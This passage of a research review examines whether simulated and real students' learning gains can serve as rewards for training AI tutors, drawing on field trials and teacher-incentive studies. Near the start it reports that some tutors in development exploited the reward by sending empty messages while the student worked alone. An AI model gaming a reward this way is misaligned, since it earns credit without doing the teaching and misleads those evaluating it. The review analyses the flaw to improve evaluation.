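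TutorRL's 83% is far above its developers' own figures, perhaps partly because the judges and instructions were different and the newer rules count naming a method too early as a handover. But its base model was judged by the same rules and did only ten points worse, so TutorRL's restraint carried over poorly to a new setting.

Macina and colleagues conclude that the simulated gain is a weak way to rank tutors and that much of it comes from the student's own attempts. Qwen3-14B gave away the solution almost every time, and its student gained nearly as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model sent an empty message in 70% of its turns, and its student still gained 0.10.

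Some tutors learned to exploit this during development by sending messages without content while the student worked alone. A fairer baseline would be a tutor that can only say "go on". Only the gain a student makes beyond that baseline should count as the effect of another tutor's teaching.

### What the tutor came to do

Because the gain shows little about how a tutor teaches, the researchers also counted the tutor's teaching moves. They used *TutorMoments-Preview*, a collection of 462 tutoring transcripts in which teachers marked more than 1,500 key moments. At 100 of these moments, the largest AI tutor took over from the human tutor, with Gemini 3.7 Flash playing the student. Another model then sorted the AI tutor's messages into 13 kinds of move.

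| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Requests for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirmations | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The fall in explaining and supplying answers is expected because the gates penalize both, but no part of the reward concerns justification. In one conversation, the student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic: Katie's, which adds 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubles. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student which option to check. The trained tutor asked what the difference was, and the student explained it. An explanation in the student's own words stays in its notes, where it can help with the next problem.

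During training, the tutor had instructions to let the student choose the method, along with the advice that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. Macina and colleagues say the tutor discovered this technique by optimizing the score, but training may have turned the advice into a habit. It is useful that the habit persisted when the tutor received plainer instructions, though finding the technique from the score alone would have been a bigger achievement.

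More guiding questions aren't always an improvement either. In another conversation, the student had to continue a sequence that starts with 2 and 6 and triples each time. The trained tutor asked for the second term, then for the rule, and then what to do with the 6, so the student only had to multiply 6 by 3. A judge model gave the tutor 0.96 out of 1 for supporting the student but 0.44 for rigour, which is how hard it pushed the student to reason. When the instructions spelled out the marking criteria, its rigour score rose to 0.67, while the Gemini and Claude models in the comparison scored between 0.79 and 0.92.

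The trained tutor also stopped setting any independent work. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that the student learns to manage alone, but the benefit comes over several problems, and each training conversation covers only one. For example, if letting the student struggle alone lowers the gain on today's test from 0.25 to 0.20 but adds 0.05 to the gain on each of the next four problems, the net benefit over the series is 0.15. A reward calculated after the first problem would include only the loss of 0.05. Training would favour independent work only if the reward covered later problems too.

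Affirmations stayed rare for a similar reason. The student was a language model, which doesn't give up when nobody encourages it, so encouragement had no effect on the score. A discouraged twelve-year-old, though, might not return for a second lesson without it.

All these results come from one simulated student and from close variants of mathematics problems. Each row of the ablation comes from a single training run. The published confidence intervals, such as 27% to 35% for handover under the full recipe, account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between runs. The gap between 31% and 61% is wide enough that it would probably appear again if the training were repeated, but the gap between 31% and 47% is less certain. The counts of moves come from the largest tutor and the ablation from the smallest, so nobody knows which part of the recipe produced which habit.

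### How closely simulated students resemble real ones

EDUARDO's student is a language model that makes real mistakes, but a tutor for people has to deal with the mistakes people make.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares the two directly. Its test set contains 382 online conversations between human tutors and middle school students about math problems. A model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the real student's message.

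| Agreement with the real student | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations | GPT-4.1 with a summary of this student's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Right or wrong when the student was | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Same mistake, when the student made one | 2% | 5% | 19% |

The simple prompt is TutorRL's with minimal changes. These figures are for GPT-4.1, so they don't measure the Llama student that TutorRL and EDUARDO used. But they do show that telling a model to behave like a student achieves little. The prompted model almost never made the real student's mistake. Its 59% for correctness is also less impressive than it looks, because both the model and the real students usually answered correctly.

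The summary in the last column came from the same conversation the model had to predict, including the student's errors. Even with this advantage, the model reproduced fewer than one in five of the student's mistakes. Perfect agreement is unrealistic because the same student might have answered differently on another day, and the highest achievable score is unknown. Three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics checked a sample and found much the same pattern.

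Teachers interviewed for *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova et al., 2025) noticed other differences after tutoring simulated students. They said the students were unnaturally attentive, showed no emotion, used complex language and sometimes contradicted themselves. *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (Sparks, 2025) reports on a study in which simulated students consistently outperformed real ones in mathematics and reading and made different kinds of mistakes.

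Training a simulator on records of real people helps. The simulator in *StudentSim* predicted a chess player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4. It also corrected its move after advice more often, 91% of the time compared with 72%. But this second measure is how often the simulator reaches the best move, which the advice pointed to. A language model wrote the advice for the chess positions, so there is no record of how the players would have responded to it. A simulator that took every hint would score 100%, even though no real student takes every hint.

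The chess tutors described at the start are also weaker evidence for good simulation than they first appear. Raters found no misleading factual error in about 67 of 74 ratings of the tutor trained with this simulator, compared with 56 for the tutor without reinforcement learning and 53 for the one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the first tutor's reward also penalized wrong descriptions of the board and favoured the intended teaching style. The GPT-5.4 version's reward did neither, so the better simulated student may explain only part of the difference. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 was only three ratings behind the one without reinforcement learning.

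### From simulated gains to human ones

Training compares lessons with one another, so a simulated student mainly needs to benefit from the same lessons a person would. One that writes too formally may do no harm, but one that always pays attention could reverse the ranking of the lessons.

Suppose a chain of five guiding questions leads an attentive student to the right method 60% of the time, and a worked example does so 50% of the time. Training would favour the questions. But suppose a person has an 80% chance of paying attention to each message, and missing any one question makes the chain fail. The person follows all five questions only 33% of the time, so the questions succeed about 20% of the time. The worked example is a single message, so it succeeds 40% of the time.

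*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) reports on a tutoring system tested both in simulation and in a real class. The simulation accurately predicted how well the simple chat mode would do, but it overestimated the tutoring mode and underestimated another aspect of the system. It also did not reveal a fault that made the quiz repeat its questions, which two participants pointed out.

Macina and colleagues did not test EDUARDO on people. The closest large trial tested a system that chooses the next problem and leaves the conversation to an ordinary chatbot. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple model of how a student's mastery grows with practice and adjusted it using data from a pilot study. Before each problem, their algorithm used this model to simulate many possible problem sequences, then chose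 the first problem of the best one. In the trial, 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei learned to program in Python over five months. All had the same chatbot, but a random half received the adaptive sequence and the others a fixed one. The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

So planning with a simulated student can help real ones. But this algorithm chose among only four difficulty levels, and its student model was based on data from similar students. EDUARDO's tutor can say anything, so it has many more ways to find lessons that work only on its simulated student.

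Smaller projects have also used learning gains to choose what students do next. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a scheduler for online courses. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* reports that the scheduler trained on a simulated learner and that its reward was a normalized learning gain like EDUARDO's. The scheduler compared favourably with two other ways of assigning work when its developers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together.

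More elaborate training doesn't always add much. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), students whose lessons followed a policy from deep reinforcement learning averaged 72.5 on the post-test, while those taught with an older method that estimates which skills a student has mastered averaged 72.3. The control group averaged 65.7.

There is less evidence about tutors that hold conversations. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on language-model tutors, found that studies commonly rate the quality of the teaching, but far fewer measure what people learned. It found especially little evidence on transfer or delayed retention.

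EDUARDO's test would need few changes for a trial with people. Students could work through a problem with the trained tutor, with its untrained version or alone, and then solve a variant without help, on the same day and again a month later. Unlike the simulated student, they could take this test without their notes. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) has already tested 2,383 people on new questions without help, though its AI tutors were general-purpose models.

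## AI tutors and students examined without them

Developers typically made the AI tutors now in schools by instructing a general-purpose chatbot to teach, and did not train most of them on students' exam results. Trials of these tutors therefore can't show what an exam-based reward would produce, but they do show how far students' accuracy with a tutor can differ from their accuracy without it. A developer can easily record students' accuracy while they use the tutor, but a reward for teaching would have to depend on their accuracy without it.

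### Practice with a chatbot, exam without one

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways and then took an exam without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The trial took place in about fifty regular classes from grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. It consisted of four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

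One group practised with only textbooks and class notes. A second had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, with a simple instruction to act as a mathematics tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The table sets the textbook group's results to 100 and uses the differences given in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*:

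| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | close to 100 |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base, the unrestricted chatbot, as a "crutch". A developer who rewarded correct answers during practice would have ranked GPT Base above the textbook, although the students who practiced with it did worst on the exam.

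Practice scores also overstated how much GPT Tutor helped students learn. Its students solved more than twice as many practice problems as the textbook group, but on the exam the safeguards did little more than prevent the harm. A student who gets a hint at every difficult step still has help that isn't available on the exam, even if the tutor never states an answer. The trial doesn't show whether the teachers' input or the restriction to hints protected these students, because GPT Tutor had both.

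Restricting when students can use a tutor can also lower their scores. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for good results. Some had only the textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first. This doesn't contradict the GPT Tutor result, because GPT Tutor restricted what help students got rather than when they could ask for it.

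Ordinary chatbots can also prepare students for questions the chatbots have never seen. Northcutt and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a final test like those used for graduate school admission. The human and AI tutors saw each student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the final one. They therefore could not drill students on those exact questions, though they could still concentrate on the types of question that such tests usually contain. Human and AI tutoring led to equivalent gains.

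### Lessons that a teacher plans

Among three field trials published in 2026, the largest gain came from a trial in which teachers decided when and how students used the AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports this trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms within each school and grade to Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that teaches through questions. The other classrooms continued with ordinary lessons.

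Teachers in the Gemini classrooms wrote the opening prompts and introduced each topic. Students then worked in pairs with Gemini, one typing while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. Afterwards the teacher led a class discussion and summed up. Google and Fab AI asked for 12 hours of these lessons over eight weeks, and classrooms averaged about 15.

Oxford MeasurEd, an outside firm, wrote and gave mathematics tests before and after the trial. Half the questions covered material from the trial period, and half covered the wider curriculum and skills from earlier grades. The Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or almost twice as large as the estimate.

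Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. In Google and Fab AI's model, the benefit was 0.25 for a student with a starting score of zero on the test's scale, about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation higher, and about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation lower. The estimated effect was about +0.35 in grade 8 but −0.08 in grade 7. The grade 7 estimate is less reliable because only 16 of the classrooms were in that grade, but the average clearly doesn't describe every class.

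Students rarely tried to get answers out of the tutor. Conversations in which they mainly wanted a solution made up 25% of the messages in the first week and 5% over the whole trial. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76%. Another Gemini model classified the conversations and messages, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The trial tested a way of teaching that included Gemini as one part. Teachers in both groups had attended the same training, but only the Gemini classrooms had regular pair work on tablets or computers followed by a discussion. A third group that did the same pair work with printed problems would have shown how much the chatbot contributed. Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' contribution as essential.

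### Help that students have to ask for

Middle school students in Tennessee mostly ignored an AI tutor that was available beside every problem. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 schools for two years. The students were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions scheduled for 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools included other practice software.

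The program raised scores on a standardized mathematics test by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. For a student who took part throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14 standard deviations. These estimates are somewhat fragile, since the main result just missed the usual significance threshold in one of the stricter checks ($p=0.051$). The students' exercises also depended on their results on the same test, so the practice may have matched the test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to compare the results with a state test that isn't linked to the website in this way.

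For the second year, the researchers could match every message to the exercise the student was working on. Nearly all students (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days. When students made a mistake, the median student asked for help just 17% of the time. The messages themselves were often minimal:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
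| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row doesn't prove that students weren't thinking, because a short reply may be all that a tutor's question calls for. But a tutor that teaches by asking questions needs students who respond at some length, and these students rarely did. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this produced no detectable change in how often students wrote.

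The gains probably came mainly from the exercises. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. A separate study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor had found an average gain of about 0.005 per hour, and about 0.009 in the classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour. Oreopoulos and Low also found that students who mastered more skills made more progress, but that among students who mastered similar numbers of skills, those who chatted more did not. Students chose how much to chat, so this comparison can't show what effect chatting had. The study had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which would have settled the question.

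Low use is common. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program that expected two 30-minute sessions a week, but students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Students made more use of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that can talk to them through a cartoon of their teacher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona used it for at least two problems a week. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but students were not randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect greater motivation among those who practised more.

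### Lower grades, mostly among students who never used the tutor

An AI assistant at the University of Maryland appeared to lower grades even though few students opened it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They gave a randomly chosen half of the instructors an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered students' questions using the course materials. In sections of the same course, students with access had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

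This assistant was very different from the tutor in Sierra Leone. It answered questions directly by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students instead. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%.

These facts might suggest a repeat of GPT Base, but the numbers don't fit that explanation. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those used it in a single session. If the whole effect came from using it, each user's grade would have had to fall by about

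$$\frac{0.37}{0.15}\approx 2.5 \text{ standard deviations,}$$

which would take an average student close to the bottom of the class. Using a chatbot once or twice can't plausibly do that. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* even states that the lower grades also appeared among students who had access but never used it.

So something else must explain most of the difference. With only 15 instructors in each group, one group may by chance have included stricter graders. The instructors may also have changed how they taught once they had the assistant. Students with access took part much less in online course activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, which may have counted towards the grade. Students in the comparison group could also use other chatbots. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost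 said the study had produced no clear findings, which seems a fair reading.

A larger group of instructors who designed their own AI tools had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Most exams were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't use AI during them. The trial also compared each class with earlier results, so a strict or lenient grader would distort the findings less than in Maryland. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the trial is good evidence that AI in university courses can help students who later have to work without it.

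### Why the results differ

The three field trials differed in almost everything that could affect learning:

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The teacher plans and leads the lesson | Students practise individually in supervised sessions | Students decide whether to open the assistant |
| Answers | Rarely given | Withheld | Given by default |
| Use | About 15 hours in nine weeks | Median student writes on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever use it |
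| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Test | Outside mathematics test after the trial | Standardized mathematics test each term | Instructors' final grades |
| Difference, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

None of these trials changed one factor while keeping the others the same, so they don't establish that students should have a teacher in charge and a tutor that withholds answers. Khanmigo also withheld answers, but its students gained much less than those in Sierra Leone. They were compared with a stronger group, since other students in the same schools were getting remedial teaching and often adaptive software. The same tutor might look far more useful where the alternative is a crowded lesson or no help.

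The clearest pattern is that students used the AI most when a teacher built the lesson around it. If one tutor raises its users' exam scores by 0.3 standard deviations but only 15% of students use it, and another raises them by 0.1 but 70% use it, the average gains across everyone enrolled are 0.045 and 0.07. A reward based on the whole class's exam scores would therefore favour the second tutor, although it helps each user less. That may be the right choice for a school. But a simulated student that answers every message can't reveal that most real students would have ignored the tutor.

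The trials provide little evidence on whether the gains last. In Tennessee, students who had used the program in the first year had no detectable lead the next autumn, but the first-year gain was so small that the researchers couldn't have detected what was left of it. In Sierra Leone, the final test came at the end of the trial. In either place, a tutor could have earned its reward for learning that was gone a few months later.

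### Teaching policies learned from real students

Researchers tried to optimize teaching using real students' results long before chatbots existed. Most of this work concerns a *policy*, a rule for choosing what a student does next, such as solving another problem, studying an example or moving on to a new topic. A computer can learn such a rule by reinforcement learning because there are a few activities to choose from and the computer can observe how students do afterwards.

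Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed this research in 2019, tracing it back to the 1960s. The learned policy did significantly better in more than half of the studies that compared one with a simpler policy, but not in the rest. The successes were most common when researchers had limited the policy's choices with ideas from psychology about how people learn. A policy that beats a random order of exercises may still be no better than the order an experienced teacher would choose.

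In later trials, too, the measured benefit depends on what the AI tutor is compared with. In the Taipei programming course from the previous section, the personalized sequence that Chung and colleagues tested beat a fixed easy-to-hard order. The deep reinforcement learning policy from that section, however, had almost no advantage over an older method that also adapted to the student. The Taipei result may also depend on the students. According to The Hechinger Report, they had volunteered for the course, many were highly motivated, and many could already program. The personalized sequence might do less for students who would rather not practise at all.

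### Why exam results make a slow and noisy reward

One student's exam result is very weak evidence of a tutor's quality, because scores also depend on prior knowledge, sleep, luck with the questions and much else. Suppose one tutor raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations more than another, a difference larger than the annual effect in Tennessee. If each tutor teaches one randomly chosen student, the better tutor's student will get the higher score only about 53% of the time. A training algorithm that always reinforced the tutor whose student scored higher would therefore reinforce the worse tutor almost as often as the better one.

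Averaging over many students reduces the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

students in each group. For a difference of 0.1 that is about 1,570 per group. If whole classes of 30 receive the same tutor and classmates' scores are only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the number rises almost fourfold, to about 200 classes per group. A pre-test reduces these numbers but doesn't remove the problem.

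Even a good trial can lead a developer to pick the wrong tutor. The estimated effect in Sierra Leone had a standard error of 0.115. If a trial with the same precision compared two tutors whose true effects differed by 0.1, the worse one would appear better about 19% of the time. Each trial would also take nine weeks, and a developer may want to compare thousands of small changes.

Exam results from real students arrive much more slowly than rewards from simulated ones. TutorRL's training run with simulated students produced rewards for about 16,000 conversations in two days. The Gemini classrooms in Sierra Leone had 871 students. If each provided one exam result every nine weeks, collecting 16,000 results would take more than three years. The tutor may also change in that time, since Google replaced the underlying Gemini model during the trial's seventh week.

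An exam at the end of a course also doesn't show which part of the teaching worked. The students in Sierra Leone exchanged about 113,000 messages with Gemini, but the classrooms provided only about 700 pairs of before-and-after scores. Because students shared devices, Google and Fab AI couldn't match conversations to individual results. A developer who rewarded every message in a successful student's course would reward the useless messages along with the helpful ones.

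Testing the student on the next question gives developers faster feedback, but that feedback may be misleading. Oreopoulos and Low mention a separate experiment with one class in the same district, in which they randomly varied access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after mistakes. The AI's help improved accuracy on the next question. On a short test a week later, the estimated effect was positive but small, and too imprecise to rule out no benefit. A tutor trained to raise the student's chance of answering the next question correctly would be rewarded for the immediate improvement, regardless of how the student did a week later.

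Training an AI tutor on real students can also harm them, because it involves trying bad lessons as well as good ones. A bad lesson does no harm to a simulated student. The students who practised with GPT Base got lower exam scores, and they can't repeat those weeks of school.

Exam results are more practical for choosing among a few finished tutors. A developer could train several versions on simulated students, then randomly assign real students to them and examine those students on questions that neither the tutors nor the simulated students have seen. If two versions differ by 0.25 standard deviations, about 250 students per version would be enough to detect the difference when each student has a separate tutor. A trial of that size would not detect small improvements, but it could have kept a school from choosing GPT Base for its practice scores.

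## Human teachers judged by test scores

Exam results may be too slow a reward for training an AI tutor, but schools have used them to reward human teachers, and economists have followed some of those teachers' students for years. Unlike an untrained AI tutor, though, these teachers already had their own ideas of what good teaching is.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the debate at the time over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests.

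In a simple version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't. One more unit of basic skills is worth $B_1$ to the school, and one more unit of reasoning is worth $B_2$. For every unit the teacher adds to basic skills, reasoning loses $k$ units. If the teacher doesn't mind uncertain pay, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is

$$b=B_1-kB_2$$

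The school should pay what the extra basic skills are worth, minus what the lost reasoning was worth. For example, let $B_1=1$ and $B_2=2$:

| Effect of one more unit of basic skills on reasoning | $k$ | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Displaces a quarter of a unit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Displaces half a unit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adds a quarter of a unit, because the two tasks support each other | −0.25 | 1.5 |

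In the second row, the school should pay no bonus even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. With a larger $k$, the formula gives a negative bonus. Teachers could then earn more by lowering scores on purpose, so in practice the school should pay a fixed wage. If scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes uncertain pay, a positive bonus should be smaller than the formula gives.

A fixed wage makes sense only if teachers will teach without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit, and that within it they will divide their effort as the employer prefers.

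### Prizes in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studies a Dutch charity's program that offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools chosen at random from 100 in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, the schools competed on their average scores in the government's district exams, with separate prizes for the best results and the most improvement. Every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received a prize such as a suit or a tea set, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary.

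The charity wanted to discourage teachers from letting weak students drop out. It therefore counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave absent students 15 marks out of 100 in most subjects, fewer than they would probably get by guessing. It also gave students in all 100 schools an exam of its own that had no effect on the prizes. The table shows the difference between prize schools and comparison schools, in standard deviations:

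| | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Government exam, for students who took it | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Charity's exam | +0.05 | −0.02 | too few schools |

About two thirds of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from getting more students to take the exam. Participation rose by seven percentage points, but the dropout rate didn't change, so the extra exam-takers would have stayed enrolled anyway. The average mark was 38, so a student who took the exam and did moderately well raised the school's score without learning anything more.

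The other third came from higher marks on the government exam, and the charity's exam showed no such gain. This comparison is uncertain because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and the charity had switched in the second year from multiple-choice questions to mostly written answers. The question format may have affected the results, though. Among the harder questions on the English exam, students in prize schools gained 3.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 2.2 on the others, and only the first gain was significant. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teachers had coached students never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, but there were only four such questions.

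The teachers' behaviour fits this explanation. Before the prizes, schools offered extra test preparation in about 40% of the periods surveyed. By the second year, this preparation was seven percentage points more common in prize schools than in comparison schools. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes didn't improve attendance. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their students reported no more homework than students elsewhere.

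In the year after the prizes ended, the gain on the formula disappeared. The remaining gain on the exam itself was too uncertain to show whether students had kept all or none of what they had learned. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that the prizes had harmed other learning, so the teachers may have added test preparation without giving up much else.

### Bonuses in India

A larger trial in India had much better results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on how much their own students improved in mathematics and language. In another 100, all teachers earned the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The remaining 100 offered no bonus.

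After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. Test-taking tricks can't easily explain all of these gains, because the students were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which didn't count towards the bonus. In mathematics, they gained about as much on new questions (4.6 percentage points) as on questions from earlier tests (4.4). They also did better on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way.

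Muralidharan and Sundararaman attributed the gains in science and social studies to progress in the rewarded subjects, mathematics and language. After they controlled for that progress, bonus schools had no further advantage in science or social studies. Language seemed to matter more than mathematics, probably because children who read better can learn more from any textbook. A test of a few subjects may therefore be a good basis for rewards if other learning depends on those subjects.

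Classroom observers saw no difference between teachers who could earn a bonus and those who could not, and about a quarter of each group were absent on unannounced visits. In interviews, however, 30% of teachers in bonus schools mentioned giving practice tests, compared with 14% in other schools, and 16% mentioned extra classes, compared with 5%. Such answers may be false, as the homework claims in Kenya were, but the interviewers asked both groups open questions, and the students of teachers who reported extra classes or practice tests did gain more.

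A bonus for test scores can improve education even if it makes teachers spend all their time on test preparation. Imagine a teacher who gives $n$ hours of good lessons without a bonus and $n+e$ hours of test preparation with one. If students learn $r$ times as much from an hour of preparation as from an hour of good teaching, the bonus helps them when

$$r(n+e)>n$$

If $r=0.25$, a teacher who gives 20 hours of good lessons would have to add more than 60 hours to make up for the switch, while one who gives only four would have to add just over 12. If $r=0.8$, the 20-hour teacher would have to add only five. Muralidharan and Sundararaman think that both factors favoured bonuses in India, because many teachers there did little teaching and good teaching was already close to exam preparation.

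Low effort can't be the whole explanation, since Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often as Indian teachers. The form of the reward may also matter. In India, once a class had reached its target, every further percentage point of improvement earned 500 rupees. In Kenya, further improvement paid only if it won the school a prize. The Kenyan prizes were also all shared, and over two years in India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for shared ones. But the Indian results were measured while teachers were still earning bonuses, so they can't show whether the gains lasted.

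### How students did in the next course

Another way to evaluate a teacher is to see how their students do in a later course taught by someone else. At most universities this comparison would be unfair, because students choose their professors and may avoid a subject after a bad start. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids both problems by using data on 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires everyone to take later courses in mathematics, science and engineering.

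The study focused on introductory calculus. All professors used the same syllabus and exam, and each graded one question for every student in the course, so a lenient grader couldn't favour their own class. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. Calculus professors also differed by about 0.05 standard deviations in their effect on students' scores in later courses, but the professors who raised calculus scores most weren't the ones who raised later scores most.

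| | Effect on calculus scores | Effect on later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Senior professors compared with lecturers, in standard deviations of professors' effects | −0.69 | +0.70 |
| Correlation between a professor's rank on this measure and in student ratings | +0.36 | −0.31 |

Carrell and West conclude that professors who raise scores in their own course harm their students' later results. When professors were ranked by their students' calculus scores and by those students' results in later courses, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. The professor who ranked last for results in later courses ranked seventh for calculus scores and sixth in student ratings.

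That conclusion is probably too strong. The underlying covariance implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the two effects, and it isn't significantly different from zero. The rankings are based on uncertain estimates for individual professors, so the −0.68 may exaggerate the conflict. The data better support the claim that success in calculus didn't predict later success. A reward based on calculus scores would therefore have been a poor way to find the professors whose students did well later.

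Nobody knows why the measures disagree. The professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced ones may have kept closer to what it tested, while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. They also consider whether students with disappointing calculus grades worked harder later to make up for them, in which case teaching calculus badly could improve a professor's results on the later-course measure.

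### College and earnings

The best evidence in favour of judging teachers by test scores comes from following students into adulthood. A teacher's *value-added* is roughly the average gain in their students' test scores. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) used school and tax records for more than a million American children. Students whose primary-school teachers had high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated that one year with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher raised earnings at age 28 by about 1%.

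Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise the present value of students' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom, or $10,000 per student in a class of 25. If these estimates are right, test scores contain useful information about good teaching.

The main dispute is whether teachers cause these differences, because schools don't usually assign students at random. Carrell and West describe a test by the economist Jesse Rothstein in which fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect their students' fourth-grade scores. Teachers can't change the previous year's scores, so some must have received students who were already doing better. The same check at the Air Force Academy found no such effect. Carrell and West also cite work by Kane and Staiger in which adjusting for students' earlier scores removed the bias. The dispute continued after 2010, and the project page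 for *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2021) lists replies to Rothstein, to another critic, Adler, and to a statement by the American Statistical Association.

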